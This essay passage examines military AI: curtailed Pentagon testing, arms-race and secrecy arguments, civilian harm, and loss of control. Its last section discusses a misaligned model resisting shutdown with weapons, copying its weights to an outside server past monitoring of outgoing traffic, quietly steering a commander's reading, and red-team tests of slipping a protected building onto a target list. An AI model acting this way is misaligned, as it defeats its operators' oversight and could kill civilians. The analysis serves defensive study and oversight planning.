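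Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon had cut in half the office that oversees operational tests. She also said that proper testing usually takes much more time than the pace of the 2025 contracts allowed. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

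Short tests are particularly risky for AI because a model can fail in surroundings that, to a person, look only slightly different from the test conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. The weapon might perform badly in the tropics, and engineers could make its performance there worse by adjusting it until it did well at the test site.

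Another argument is that uncertainty can lead to rivalry. Nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter in a major war, so governments may overestimate their importance and spend more on them to avoid falling behind. Rivals see this spending and respond. Because peacetime tests reveal so little, governments also have a reason to try the weapons in real conflicts.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf blames AI developers for replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones and describes the result as a "race to the bottom". The AI Now Institute goes further, calling the arms-race narrative "unsubstantiated" and describing it as a justification for deploying AI that nobody has properly tested.

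The Pentagon replies that delay also gets people killed. That argument is strong in Ukraine, where a unit may lose soldiers this week because it lacks a drone that can resist jamming. It is weaker for planning software for a war that hasn't started. The Chinese military's procurement notices show that the rivalry with China is more real than AI Now suggests, but nothing in them suggests that a few more months of American testing would give China a decisive lead.

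Speed and testing can also be compatible. CNAS accepts the need for urgency but expects the advantage to go to whoever has reliable systems. Commanders may not use an agent they don't trust, however early it arrives. In the defence act for 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that requirement because it is law. How much this helps depends on how demanding the framework is.

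Rivalry also encourages secrecy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect governments to restrict publications and international collaboration as civilian AI research becomes more useful to armies. These restrictions would make agents harder to control, because researchers learn about agents' faults largely from published tests.

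EdgeRunner's study is a small example of the secrecy around military AI. The company published its results on refusals and released one set of questions, but keeps its tests of military skills private for national security reasons. Only members of the US military and civil servants may ask to audit them. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since an enemy could study the tests for weaknesses.

A general move toward secrecy is still mostly a prediction. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both published long accounts of the 2026 break-ins, even though the military also used Anthropic's models.

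### Whether autonomy spares civilians

Some people expect military AI to reduce harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot could follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching car is hostile may shoot to survive. A robot can wait to find out, because the army would lose only a machine if the car attacked it. The robot can also record the encounter, which helps investigators afterwards.

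The evidence that military AI can protect civilians is better for software that checks targets than for drones that choose them. Comparing satellite images might have prevented the school strike in Minab. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was cheap enough to lose, but it still killed three people. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait before attacking, but this protects civilians only if its designers make it wait.

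Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons won't increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war, though they consider this optimistic. They object that governments will find it easier to start wars if fewer of their own soldiers die. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but more than doubled the number of wars, total civilian deaths would still rise.

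They don't estimate how many more wars to expect, and much of their evidence comes from how earlier military technologies affected conflict. They also argue, without relying on a forecast, that an army with few people at the front has fewer witnesses, so its leaders and the public may not find out that a weapon is failing. Arkin's recordings could replace some of the missing witnesses if the army released them.

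### Weapons and lasting control

Access to weapons makes malfunction, misuse and misalignment more harmful, even if it makes none of them more common. If a model invents a fact in a target file, the error can kill people, while the same error in a sales report may cost a company money.

Military use would matter most if a misaligned system sought power, because weapons could help it resist the people trying to switch it off. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case would be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. They do not estimate how likely the worst case is.

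Today's weapons would be of little use to such a system. An attack drone flies once, for a limited distance, after people have charged, armed and launched it. The vision model aboard recognises objects but does not plan beyond the flight. A planning model at headquarters can reason about much longer periods, but CNAS notes that such systems generally lack the authority to carry out decisions. To keep control of an armed force, a model would need people, or machines working without them, to keep refuelling and repairing the force's equipment.

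This is a strong objection to claims about the near future, but it depends on armies keeping planning separate from action. CNAS expects growing pressure to connect the two, because a planning model is more useful when it has access to command systems. Agent Network, a project in the Pentagon's January strategy, is meant to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy doesn't specify which steps a person would still have to approve.

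A model could also influence events without any authority over weapons. A model that selects what a commander reads could steer the commander's decisions for months without any order looking wrong. CNAS (2026) expects that people will be unable to supervise everything military AI does and will have to trust it.

An AI agent would more plausibly gain lasting control by starting with computers than with drones. CNAS singles out the possibility that a model copies itself to an outside system and keeps running there, beyond its operators' control. CNAS thinks national security agencies may face this first, since they are the most likely to deploy the models that are best at hacking.

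Copying a large model is not easy to hide. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, so sending it at one gigabit a second would take about an hour and a half, and the copy would need a powerful server to run. A closed network would block the attempt. Networks used for offensive cyber operations can't be fully closed, so safety there depends on whether anyone is monitoring the outgoing traffic.

The agents in the 2026 break-ins did not attempt anything of this kind, and there is no evidence that they could have prevented their operators from stopping them. The break-ins don't fit well on the 0-to-5 warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in actual use, but the break-ins happened during tests and still harmed or endangered outsiders.

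The Pentagon could test its defences before a misaligned model appears. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, gets the same access to email and code as a real agent and tries to cause harm unnoticed. For an agent connected to Maven, the team could try to add a protected building to the target list, and the Pentagon would learn whether anyone noticed before an officer approved the strike.
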